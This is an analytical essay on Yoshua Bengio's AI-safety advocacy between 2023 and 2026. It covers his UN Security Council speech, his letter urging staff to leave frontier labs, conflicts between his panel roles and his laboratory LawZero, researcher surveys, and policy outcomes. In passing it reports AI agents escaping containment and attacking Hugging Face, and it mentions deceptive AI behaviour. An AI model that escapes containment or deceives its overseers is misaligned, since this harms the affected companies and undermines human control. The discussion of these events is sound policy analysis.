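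The September brief presents a closer conflict. In it, the panel questioned how developers train agents, and LawZero is trying to build an alternative to that training. Bengio may well be right about the training, and 39 other experts worked on the panel with him. Even so, readers should know that he was co-chairing an assessment of a problem his laboratory had been promised public money to solve. The UN could reduce doubts about such conflicts by publishing each member's funding and outside interests alongside the findings.

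The panel will lose its most prominent supporter when Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026. He backed the September brief and called for a new international body to set standards for AI. At a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, he urged member states to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI's risks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The panel will bring its next annual report to New York in May 2027, less than five months into his successor's term.

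## Autumn 2026: Bengio campaigns again while leading institutions

On 21 September 2026 the UN panel published its brief on the Hugging Face attack, which recommended no policy. Two days later Bengio, the panel's co-chair, asked the UN Security Council for licensing of frontier AI. In October he urged safety-minded employees to leave the frontier companies, and in November he called for a stop to developing ever more capable AI systems. He had continued some campaigning while building institutions, including writing a letter in support of California's SB 1047. But in 2023 he spoke mainly as a professor, while by autumn 2026 he was also co-chairing a scientific panel that is meant to be neutral and running a laboratory to which two governments had just promised money.

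### The speech to the Security Council

France, which held the Council's presidency in September, convened the session. Bengio briefed the members together with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. Members had already discussed AI in 2023 and 2024, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. This was the first session to concentrate on safety and the possible loss of human control, according to El Balad's *مجلس الأمن يعقد جلسة رفيعة المستوى حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Bengio later wrote that the Council had met "for the first time" on a danger of this kind, which is true only in that narrow sense.

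In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he asked the members to agree that no company or country should develop an AI system that could cause large-scale harm. Developers would have to demonstrate to independent experts that a system was safe to train and safe to deploy. He wanted licences and compulsory liability insurance, as in medicine, aviation and nuclear energy, and a shared way of reporting incidents based on a common definition.

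This amounts to a compulsory outside audit at two points. The European code that Bengio helped to write focuses on when a model reaches the market and lets the company judge whether the remaining risks are acceptable. Under his new proposal, the developer would have to persuade outside experts before training began, when there was no finished model to test. The experts would presumably examine the training method, the behaviour of smaller models and the security of the data centre. It is doubtful that any developer could honestly pass with present knowledge. The rule might therefore in effect ban the largest training runs until the science improves, which seems to be roughly what Bengio wants.

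Insurance would work differently, because an insurer that might have to pay for the next Hugging Face attack has a reason to inspect a developer's safeguards and charge a careless company more. But no insurer could cover the disasters Bengio fears most. Even in nuclear energy, one of his examples, many countries cap what a plant's operator must pay and leave the rest to the state.

Bengio also told the Council not to accept the companies' claim that competition gives them no choice. "The race is not a law of nature," he said, but the product of choices that the companies make. Even so, he advised governments not to count on the companies slowing down. In May 2023 he had described the same race as turning into "a vicious circle", according to Fortune (2023), which placed less blame on the companies.

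In reply, Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand" and that such bodies should share best practices instead of building a global regulatory scheme. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted closer cooperation and equal weight for development and security, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. Kratsios and Bengio start from much the same fact, that nobody fully understands these systems, but Kratsios concludes that regulation should wait, while Bengio concludes that development should. More evidence from a scientific panel would not settle that disagreement, because it is about who should have to wait while the evidence is missing.

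### The October letter to company staff

On 8 October, Transformer published Bengio's open letter to AI researchers, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (Bengio, 2026). He argued that safety work inside the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicted with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He accepted that chief executives face pressure from shareholders and rivals, but rejected their argument that they must get ahead of China or of one another, because he thought neither country nor any of the companies was prepared to build AI safely.

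He also wrote that he did not believe sufficient government regulation would come in time, although he had spent three years writing reports and rules for governments and had addressed the Security Council two weeks earlier. That is why he turned to employees. A company cannot train a frontier model without skilled people, and they can leave without waiting for a treaty.

Bengio conceded that there are real reasons to stay, above all that staff have far more information and resources than the public. He quoted Jacob Coxon, who had recently quit Anthropic, on colleagues who accept that the race is happening and try to do their own part as safely as possible. Coxon called this attitude resignation, but there is also a serious argument for it. If the company will train the model anyway, a careful researcher may catch a fault that a less careful replacement would miss. Bengio answers that the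 same researcher also helps the company release the next model. He told CBS News in November that even safety staff "in some ways, are contributing to this".

Many employees had already tried to change things from inside. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development deliberately. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, who added that he would like laboratories to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. The statement suggests that insiders can offer both the expertise needed to measure or limit training runs and influence that companies find hard to ignore, especially when it comes from their own chief scientists. It was not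 a response to Bengio's letter, which came out three months later.

Washington did not grant the signatories' request. In September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The signatories had also asked only for the ability to slow down, while Bengio wanted a slowdown to begin.

Some safety staff had reached a similar conclusion before Bengio wrote. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) argued that competition pushes all frontier companies to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would hurt them too much. He was about to join METR, an outside evaluator. Such evaluators can speak more freely than employees and still work on real models, if the companies give them access.

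Whether leaving does good depends heavily on how many people leave. If most of the July signatories resigned together, the companies would have to slow down, but if only thirty of the most cautious left, the race would probably continue with fewer people inside to object. The nonprofits also could not hire all the signatories, since even the 200 or so employees LawZero hopes to have would be only about a sixth of that number. Bengio's letter would be stronger if it had dealt with this problem, perhaps by asking staff to pledge to leave once enough colleagues had made the same pledge.

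### A second letter, and LeCun's answer

Bengio and Hinton were also among 415 scientists who signed an open letter about AI systems with hacking abilities, according to Punto Informatico's *Oltre 400 scienziati chiedono la supervisione dell'AI*. The letter called for organisations that build or test such systems to keep them physically disconnected from outside networks by default. It also called for an international body to set standards for containment and alignment, and to keep a register of failures. Developers would report every containment failure to that body, which might eventually make the reports public.

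LeCun did not sign the letter. He argued that the recent incidents came from engineering failures, not existential risks, according to The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for global AI oversight*. Most of the letter's remedies would also suit his diagnosis, since measures such as physically separating a test machine from the internet are engineering. He and Bengio could therefore want the same precaution while disagreeing about the long-term danger. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology commissioner, thought the AI Act was already sufficient to deal with rogue systems.

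### November: computing power, Paris and Barbados

Bengio went further in the November interview with CBS News, saying that the urgent task was to stop "this crazy advance toward more and more capable systems" that nobody was sure how to control. He said the problem was most acute in computing power, most of which was going into training future systems when people could be using existing ones for the benefit of society.

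Computing power is an attractive target for regulators because inspectors can count chips and data centres, but it is also an imprecise one, as Bengio knew from his work on the European code. When he spoke to CBS, he did not propose a limit. He said the right way to slow down and the right kind of oversight were an interesting discussion, but one that would not happen until people understood the danger. The request in the 2023 pause letter had been smaller but more exact.

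Bengio compared the stakes to those of a war and said governments could act, but only if enough people demanded it. This fits the doubts about regulation in his October letter. In 2023 he had brought senators a list of measures, and now he was trying to get voters to press politicians for such measures.

On 9 November he took part in talks that President Emmanuel Macron convened in Paris. About fifty people attended in person or by video, and ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) listed him among the researchers. The talks produced a declaration, published in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which listed the September session of the Security Council among the efforts it built on. Developers promised to let qualified independent experts evaluate their advanced models, to publish the known risks and to set up ways of shutting the models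 down. Governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. The signatories would also put non-sensitive test results in a public repository.

Ten companies signed the declaration, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, but only six countries did: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. The United States sent its Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, but did not sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists LawZero among the research groups that supported the declaration. The text set no shared limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA thought it was too weak. Of the measures Bengio had called for in his September speech, the companies accepted outside experts but not the duty to prove safety before training, and nobody agreed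 to licences.

Two weeks later Guterres and the prime minister of Barbados, Mia Mottley, held their summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres wanted governments to develop his proposed framework within a year, with independent oversight. Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The formal call to action, however, was for more investment in AI capacity in poorer countries.

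The UN panel served as a source of authority in Bridgetown. Guterres told the summit that its approach must always rest on independent science like the panel's, according to ABC Color's *Guterres advierte del aumento en "riesgos" de la IA* (2026). The day before, the panel had published a brief on how countries are building the capacity to evaluate AI systems in their own languages and cultures. That subject was far from a halt to frontier training, and probably closer to what most governments at the summit wanted to hear.

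### What changed between 2023 and 2026

| | 2023 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing down | A pause of at least six months on systems more powerful than GPT-4 | A stop to ever more capable systems, with no stated end |
| Proof of safety | A law against fully training a potentially catastrophic system before showing that it would be safe | Independent experts must be satisfied before training and before deployment |
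| Permission to develop | Licences, and a register of large models | Licences |
| Cost of doing harm | Criminal penalties | Compulsory liability insurance |
| Company researchers | Discuss what would happen if they succeeded | Leave, if they put safety first |
| Alternative laboratories | A publicly funded network | Join LawZero and similar bodies |

Most of these demands repeat earlier ones, but the appeal to resign is new, and the proposed stop no longer has an end date. The evidence has changed more than the demands. In 2023 Bengio had to argue from what future systems might do, which critics could call speculation. In September 2026 he could describe agents that had already escaped their containment and attacked a company, while the head of that company, a fellow speaker, sat beside him.

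His offices also changed how the press described him. In 2023 Axios had described him as one of "two professors". The Indian Express identified him at the Security Council as co-chair of the panel that the General Assembly had created. The title probably helped him get a hearing from governments that would pay little attention to an open letter. But its effect is easy to exaggerate, because alarm about AI was already widespread. During the General Assembly's week of speeches, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

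### Advocates and honest brokers

In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four ways scientists can deal with policy. A pure scientist publishes research and takes no interest in how it is used. A science arbiter answers factual questions from people who have decisions to make. An issue advocate argues for one course of action to try to narrow the choice. An honest broker sets out the range of options and leaves the choice to others. If a visitor asks where to have dinner, the advocate recommends one restaurant, while the broker hands over a guide to all of them.

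Pielke thought all four roles were legitimate. He objected to "stealth" advocates, who push a policy while claiming only to report the science. He also thought honest brokering usually takes a committee with varied views, because one expert rarely sees every option.

Bengio was openly an advocate at the Security Council and in Transformer. His role on the International AI Safety Report is between arbiter and broker, since the Report answers factual questions and describes ways to reduce risks without telling ministers which to adopt. The UN panel has a similar job, and in its September brief it acted as an honest broker by listing defences from aviation and nuclear power as options. The panel is also closer to Pielke's varied committee, because its members have to agree on the text, while Bengio can overrule everyone on the Report.

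His other posts fit Pielke's four roles less neatly. In Brussels he helped write rules under a law that others had passed, which is none of the four. LawZero does research to show that one technical approach, Scientist AI, works, and it asks governments to fund that approach, so as its director he is an advocate for it. In Canada he chairs the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, where the government expects his opinions. That post raises questions mainly because the same government has promised his laboratory C$150 million.

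Pielke's charge of stealth does not really apply to Bengio, who says plainly what he wants. But listeners may not know whether he is speaking for the panel or for himself. The panel's brief did not estimate how likely or how near a severe loss of control was. Two days later he told the Security Council that "the dangers are real and imminent". That week he also spoke at a meeting at UN headquarters, where he repeated the brief's three conditions for loss of control. He then added that if capabilities kept growing and nobody solved alignment, it was "almost certain" that some AI systems would be smart enough to get through our defences, according to ChinaTechNews' *Experts warn about AI safety at UN forum* (2026). A diplomat in the audience could easily have thought that this prediction, which was his own, came from the panel's 40 scientists, as the three conditions did.

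### The conflict of roles

A slowdown would help LawZero, and Bengio has practically said so. "What we and others like us lack is time, and people like you," he wrote to staff at the frontier companies. If those companies stopped, LawZero would have longer to catch up, and it could hire some of the safety researchers who left them. In the same letter he announced that Canada and Germany had committed more than $200 million to LawZero, though the laboratory's own announcement qualified the amount with "up to". He added that it had "a plan to secure billions more". His third closing request to the Security Council was that governments work together on technical solutions that make AI safe by design, which is how he describes LawZero's work.

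The day before ministers announced the funding, Bengio told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed treaties to manage it. The Times of Israel carried the interview together with news of the award.

None of this shows that he is insincere. He was asking for licences and nonprofit laboratories almost two years before he had a laboratory, so he held these views before he had an institutional interest in them. LawZero has no shareholders, and his proposals would bind it too, since a highly capable Scientist AI would need a licence and outside approval like any other system. But anyone who founds an organisation on one diagnosis will find it hard to notice evidence against that diagnosis, however honest they are, and Bengio has admitted that he engaged in this kind of motivated thinking earlier in his career.

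His main defence is to keep his roles separate, as he did at the launch of the UN panel's first report and when he talked about treaties in February. In the October letter he was also open about his interest, naming LawZero, its public funding and its need for staff. He was less open at the Security Council. There he said he was working towards AI that stays under human control, but did not mention that he ran a laboratory for that purpose or that two UN member states had promised it money a week earlier.

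The Report's formal safeguards include a disclaimer and printed dissents, and Ireland's nominee successfully used the right to dissent in 2024. But the most recent edition came out in February 2026, before governments promised LawZero money and before Bengio called for a stop. Nobody has yet had to decide whether a chair in that position should have the final say on the Report's wording about loss of control.

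The UN panel's need for consensus is a stronger protection. In September its members published a text more restrained than what their co-chair was saying, which is the best evidence so far that any safeguard against his influence works in practice. However, consensus governs only the text. It does not stop a co-chair from mixing the panel's findings with his own opinions in a speech, and it does not require him to disclose his funders. Critics had already questioned the panel's independence over its links to donors, and his laboratory is a more direct example of such links.

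LawZero's board is supposed to keep the laboratory true to its mission, but Bengio sits on the board, and it is not known to have overruled him. The board also has no duty to protect the neutrality of the Report or the UN panel.

The obvious remedy is for Bengio to recuse himself from particular decisions. He need not stop campaigning, and the panel would lose a great deal if it excluded scientists with opinions. But the panel's comprehensive report, due in 2027, may well have to compare ways of making agents safe, some of which compete with Scientist AI for public money. Ressa or another member could lead that comparison, and the panel could publish a statement that Bengio was not involved.

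## Did the institutions outlast the attention, and how much was Bengio's doing?

Alarm about AI safety made headlines in spring 2023 and again by autumn 2026. The best period for judging the effect of Bengio's institutions is the one in between. If they mattered, they should have kept working and kept their official backing while the press covered other things.

### News coverage and public opinion

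Nobody seems to have published a count of news stories about extinction risk for 2023 to 2026, so the evidence on whether the alarm of 2023 faded has to come from studies of AI news in general. The most useful is *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative*, a preprint that analysed 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025. Coverage rose in October 2024 and January 2025, around major developments in AI, and gradually declined in mid-2025.

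The study began more than a year after the open letters, so it can't show how high coverage was in 2023. But such rises and falls are normal. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a Swedish study, described earlier research in which coverage of generative AI jumped with major breakthroughs and policy debates. The alarm of 2023 probably faded, though it is hard to say by how much.

AI news is also a poor proxy for news about AI's dangers, since most of the headlines from 2024 and 2025 were neutral or positive. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* concluded from several studies that the industry, more than its critics, sets the tone of AI coverage. It also cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who thinks some journalists give extinction too much space at the expense of present problems. Both can be right if a few frightening stories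 stand out among many positive ones. The concerns that leading English-language outlets did report included privacy, biased data, cybersecurity and misinformation, according to research reviewed in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News* (2024).

Attention returned suddenly in September 2026. On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and one post in his thread had 24.1 million views when Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced it. Zeteo reported that the thread soon dominated headlines and cable news. The attack on Hugging Face two months earlier had already given journalists a concrete example of what Coxon feared, and neither story came from Bengio's institutions.

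Public opinion may have been steadier than news coverage. In October 2025, a few months after the decline in AI headlines, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity. According to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53 per cent said it was somewhat or very likely, and 63 per cent thought AI was likely to become too advanced for humans to control. These results cast some doubt on the idea that public concern disappears when journalists lose interest. But without an earlier poll using the same question, nobody can tell whether concern had risen or fallen since 2023.

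The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a September 2026 poll in which about two-thirds of respondents warned of a "moderate risk". Calling something a moderate risk is different from calling it likely, so this poll and the one from a year earlier do not show that concern grew by a dozen points.

People also give up nothing by telling a pollster that AI may destroy humanity. In the YouGov survey, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. Public worry allows politicians to act on AI safety, but it doesn't oblige them to fund it or pass laws.

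### What AI researchers told surveys

The field's standing rests partly on what AI researchers think. The longest record of their opinions comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, which surveyed researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The results of the latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026.

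The survey's organisers emailed researchers at 19,874 addresses who had published at six major venues in 2023, according to the Hungarian business site Portfolio (*Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek*, 2026). About 10 per cent replied. After removing people invited by mistake, the organisers analysed 1,580 responses. Staff at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies have been publishing less at such venues.

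By December 2024, the median researcher put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 per cent, up from 5 per cent in 2023. A fairly small movement of opinion could have doubled the median, because people tend to answer such questions with round numbers, and the median moves from 5 to 10 as soon as half of them say 10 or more. In the later survey 51 per cent gave such an answer, compared with between a third and a half in 2023, depending on the wording, as AI Impacts reported at the time.

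Researchers gave these answers in December 2024, 21 months before publication and a month before the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report. By then they could have read the open letters and the interim edition, but LawZero and the UN panel did not yet exist. The institutions for which Bengio is now best known therefore cannot explain why researchers changed their minds between 2023 and 2024.

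The share of respondents who wanted more or much more research on AI safety was 72 per cent in December 2024, hardly changed from 70 per cent in 2023 and a similar share in 2022. Most researchers in the survey therefore supported such work before Bengio signed either open letter. Opinion may still have shifted, because respondents were judging whether they wanted more research than there was at the time. If the amount of safety research grew and the same share still wanted more, their idea of the right amount must have grown too.

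Supporting research did not necessarily mean supporting a slowdown. When the researchers were asked which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent slower. The share choosing "much slower" rose from 5 to 9 per cent. Bengio's call for a halt would still have been a minority position among them.

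Some AI researchers reject the survey's approach. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined an invitation to take part after reading the questions. He told Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replied to critics that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate the survey's robustness. Her reply doesn't resolve the problem that Dietterich illustrates, because if researchers who find the subject silly are less likely to answer, the sample will be more worried than the field.

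A survey that did not mention extinction produced very different results. In June and July 2024, O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked AI researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that worried them most (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They invited 99,516 people who had recently published papers and analysed 4,260 responses. Only 3 per cent of those who answered the question named existential risk, and 4 per cent named alignment and control. Malicious use came first with 10.6 per cent, followed by other misuse, misinformation and jobs. Overall, 87 per cent thought AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks.

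The two surveys are compatible because one measures how people respond to a particular danger when somebody raises it, and the other measures which danger they raise themselves. A researcher could give AI a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry more about fraud, which is certain to happen. Bengio wants loss of control to be a priority for the field, and by that standard O'Donovan and colleagues' result is discouraging.

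The survey is less discouraging for AI safety as a whole. O'Donovan and colleagues describe the field as prioritizing speculative, long-term risks, but the International AI Safety Report also covers cyberattacks, scams and unreliable systems. By that broader definition, the survey's top answer was a safety concern.

More recent surveys are harder to use. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changed. "Catastrophic" included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction. In October 2026 nearly 40 per cent of researchers in a survey by the online publication Cybernews wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra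 celui mai mare risc al AI*. The survey had only 103 respondents, so the result is compatible with no change since 2024.

### Mandates, public money and law

Official mandates kept growing after AI news coverage declined. The European Commission published its code of practice in July 2025. The UN General Assembly created its scientific panel in August, within weeks of the headline study's end, and California's governor signed SB 53 in September. Officials and legislators had been working on all three for a year or more, so the timing doesn't prove that they were indifferent to the news.

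Britain also kept funding AI safety work. In April 2025 the government announced that it would give Mila a £720,000 contract, without competition, for researchers and writers to work on the International AI Safety Report, according to *One Expert, Many Seats* (Kahl, 2026). Peter Kahl, an independent commentator, drew on a procurement notice and ministers' answers in the House of Lords. He also reported that the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the UK AI Security Institute, had raised £27 million from government, industry and philanthropists by February 2026 and was supporting 60 projects.

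LawZero leads one of those projects, with a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months. Bengio sits on the fund's advisory board, but ministers told the Lords that the board has no part in choosing who gets grants. The grant is a small fraction of the C$300 million that Canada and Germany promised in September 2026. Bengio's organizations received modest public sums while AI risk drew less attention, and the promise of a very large sum came only after public alarm had returned.

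The table sets the available figures side by side. A dash marks a gap, and doesn't mean that nobody has collected the figure.

| Measure | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI news of all kinds | — | Rise in October | Rise in January, decline by mid-year | — |
| News about extinction risk | — | — | — | — |
| Online searches about AI risk | — | — | — | — |
| US adults who fear that AI may destroy humanity | — | — | 53% call it likely | About two-thirds see a "moderate risk" |
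| AI researchers' median estimate of extinction or similar | 5% | 10% | — | — |
| AI researchers who want more safety research | 70% | 72% | — | — |
| Official scientific reviews | UK commissions the Report | Interim edition | First full edition; UN creates its panel | Second full edition; UN panel's first report |
| Law | Biden's order in the US | EU AI Act in force | Trump revokes the order; California passes SB 53 | EU can enforce its rules on general-purpose AI |
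| Public money for Mila's work on the Report and for LawZero | — | — | £720,000 contract notice for Mila | Up to £697,756 from Britain; up to C$300 million promised by Canada and Germany |
| Safety's share of AI research papers | — | — | — | — |
| Policy documents that cite the Report | — | — | — | — |

Citations in policy documents would be the most direct evidence that officials use the Report. A count of them would be more convincing if someone read the documents and separated those that rely on a finding from those that mention the Report in passing. A California State Assembly committee put the Report's charts on its slides, which shows that someone there found them convenient, but not that they changed any legislator's vote.

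Safety's share of published papers would be a useful check on the surveys, because researchers can sincerely want more safety research and expect other people to do it. If 72 per cent want more but the share of papers stays the same, that support has done little to change what researchers work on. If the share has grown, the next question would be who paid for the growth, because company laboratories and charities also fund safety research.

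### The political turn of 2025

Coverage fell in 2025, just as the US government turned against much of the language of AI safety. That makes the year a good test of whether the institutions could last, though the test was harder in Washington than in Brussels or London.

| Body or measure | When coverage fell in 2025 | After a change of government | After its leader's departure |
|---|---|---|---|
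| The Report | Continued, with two extra updates | Kept British support; lost American backing | Not yet tested |
| UK AI Security Institute | Continued testing models | Continued under Labour, later with a new name and a narrower remit | — |
| US AI Safety Institute | Continued testing models | Continued with a new name | — |
| Biden's executive order | Already gone | Revoked on Trump's first day | Does not apply |
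| European code of practice | Published in July 2025 | Not yet tested | The drafters have finished; the AI Office uses the code |
| UN panel | Created in August 2025 | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |
| LawZero | Launched in June 2025 | Not yet tested | Not yet tested |

Whether these measures lasted depended more on who had the power to end them than on how famous their supporters were. The executive order was the clearest loss and the easiest to abolish, because a new president could revoke it alone. A government that dislikes the AI Act must persuade other member states and the European Parliament to change it. The Report survived the American refusal because its staff and mandate did not depend on Washington.

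Britain's institute, the Report and the European code all survived, but came to do less about bias and discrimination. The reasons differed, but together the changes left official work focused mainly on the most severe dangers, with fairness and rights less central.

National security probably explains part of this. A minister with no interest in AI safety as a cause may still want to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon or break into a power station. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports a survey of American national security professionals. Most of those who answered thought the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe was at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute supported the survey, so it is not a neutral measure, but the respondents included former senior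 officials and retired military officers, whom open letters do not always reach.

The American and British institutes went on testing the same kinds of models for many of the same dangers, so it is too harsh to say that AI safety survived by becoming something else. But people who had hoped that AI safety would also protect workers, minorities and privacy have reason to think that this part of the work proved less durable.

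### Capabilities, incidents and insiders

AI models became much more capable between 2023 and 2026, and this alone might have made governments take safety more seriously. It would also explain why public alarm and new institutions appeared together. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and the letter calling for a pause used it as the benchmark two weeks later. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. A year later that date moved to 2047, the largest shift in the survey series, and by December 2024 it was 2042.

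AI capabilities rose throughout the period, so timing cannot rule them out as a cause. The best evidence that they are not a sufficient explanation is that governments responded so differently to the same models. In 2025 the Trump administration dropped Biden's order, the Commission published its code of practice and the UN created a panel. Better models can make a government feel that it must act, but they don't determine whether it commissions scientists, restricts companies or builds more data centres.

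However, the Trump administration also moved towards more testing in May and June 2026, only a few months after refusing to back the Report. It made agreements with more companies and issued an order inviting them to give the government early access. This is probably the strongest case that capabilities were the main cause, since there is no sign that Bengio or his institutions persuaded the White House.

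The attack that Hugging Face disclosed in summer 2026 came too late to have caused any of these developments. The UN panel had already published its preliminary report on 1 July, and Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports that Bengio was already warning of "growing evidence of deceptive AI behavior". By then the Report was in its second full edition, the code had been in use for a year and LawZero had a letter of intent from Canada.

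The attack may well have caused much of what came next. The panel's September brief was about it, and world leaders talked about AI far more than they had in earlier years. Bengio told the Security Council that he was speaking "at a moment of global awakening". As evidence, he cited what AI agents had done in recent months, and he did not credit the Report or the panel.

Canada and Germany had taken an interest in LawZero by February 2026, before the incidents, but named a sum only in September, after them. The incidents therefore can't explain why the ministers chose LawZero, but they may explain why the ministers promised so much. Officials may also have agreed on the amount before July and waited for a suitable conference to announce it. Settling the question would require the negotiating papers.

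People inside the companies added to the pressure. In July, more than a thousand asked the US government to help develop ways to slow automated AI development. In September, Coxon resigned, and Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests models for safety, said publicly that colleagues really believed AI could kill everyone. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catastrophe* (2026) reported that recent news, including Coxon's statement, had caught the attention of some members of Congress. In August, policy experts had told the magazine that legislation looked unlikely that session.

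Coxon resigned eight days before the ministers announced LawZero's funding. Two governments could hardly have agreed on C$300 million in that time, so his post probably didn't cause the award, though it may have helped the announcement. The July statement is a more likely cause, although it called for American action and didn't mention funding for a Canadian laboratory.

By November capabilities were again the main source of new alarm. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and on 5 November METR reported that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, judged by scores on well-specified tests. They attributed most of the increase to help from AI models. Anthropic withheld the most important data as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the estimate. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should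 they be?* (2026), the report still frightened many specialists, even though the midterm elections dominated the news at the time.

### The case for attention

Someone who thinks the letters mattered most can argue that institutions only met a demand that public alarm had created. The order of events in 2023 supports this view, since the letters appeared in March and May, and by November Britain had held a summit and commissioned the Report. Governments had known about AI safety research for years without requesting an international review of it.

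In a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about "the risk of extinction from AI", a single sentence that scientists and company chiefs had signed less than four months earlier. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) point out in *AI going rogue?* that a year after the speech, the Commission made Bengio, a leading voice on such risks, one of the chairs for its code of practice.

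The example is weaker evidence about the code. The code existed because the AI Act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021, required one. Public alarm may have affected which risks the code covered and who wrote it, but it didn't create the requirement. Von der Leyen's speech is better evidence that the extinction statement made the subject respectable at the highest level, as its organisers had intended.

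The events of September 2026 also support the case for attention. Canada had been friendly to LawZero since February at the latest, but it gave the laboratory a funding figure only when AI was all over the news. If support had depended on institutions and patient work, the money would probably have arrived in an ordinary month.

But by the second wave of alarm, there were also more institutions in place to respond. In May 2023 there was no international scientific body to assess AI's dangers and no laboratory of the kind Bengio wanted, and the first edition of the Report took another year. In 2026 the UN panel assessed the Hugging Face attack about two months after OpenAI's part in it became public, and ministers who wanted to pay for safer AI had a laboratory with a board and a research plan. Attention can create demand for action within days, but an organisation takes longer to set up.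 Without one, officials are more likely to hold a summit and sign a declaration.

Attention therefore explains the institutions' beginnings better than their survival. Nobody had to decide again in 2025 whether the Report should exist, because Britain had promised a secretariat and Bengio had already appointed his writers. But the institutions had been through only one fairly short lull in attention, so their survival doesn't show that they could have lasted indefinitely without another wave of alarm.

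### What would exist without Bengio

LawZero would not exist without Bengio. He conceived its research programme, recruited its first staff from people around Mila and attracted donors with his name. Others had studied AI systems that only answer questions long before he did, and someone else might have founded a laboratory to build one. But a less famous founder with the same untested design would probably not have been promised C$300 million.

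The British government would almost certainly have commissioned the Report without Bengio. Sunak had proposed an international panel before the summit, and several other distinguished scientists could have chaired it. Bengio's influence lies in particular decisions that a more cautious chair might not have made. He kept inviting Narayanan and Kapoor despite their scepticism. He added a signed note in January 2025, when OpenAI's o3 results had made the text out of date, and he began issuing updates between editions.

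People other than Bengio wrote most of the International AI Safety Report. Sören Mindermann and Daniel Privitera led the work on the first full edition under him, and Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of the second. More than 100 independent experts contributed to the 2026 edition, according to its launch announcement, and the secretariat in London and Montreal gathered their comments and turned them into a text. Officials in the British science department kept the project going through a change of government. News stories rarely name these people and generally describe the result as Bengio's report.

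UN member states would have created their scientific panel without Bengio. They had agreed on the idea in 2024, and according to Kahl more than 2,600 people applied for the panel's 40 places, so there was no shortage of scientists. Bengio's effect on the panel is harder to judge than his effect on the Report, because he shares the chair with Ressa and the members have to agree. The panel might have given loss of control less space without him. But it included specialists who knew the evidence, and after the Hugging Face attack almost any scientific panel would have wanted to discuss it.

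Much the same applies to the European code, where Bengio was one of nine people responsible for the safety chapter. The published drafts don't show which sentences are his. His most valuable contribution may have been his reputation, which made it harder for companies to claim that the drafters didn't understand the technology.

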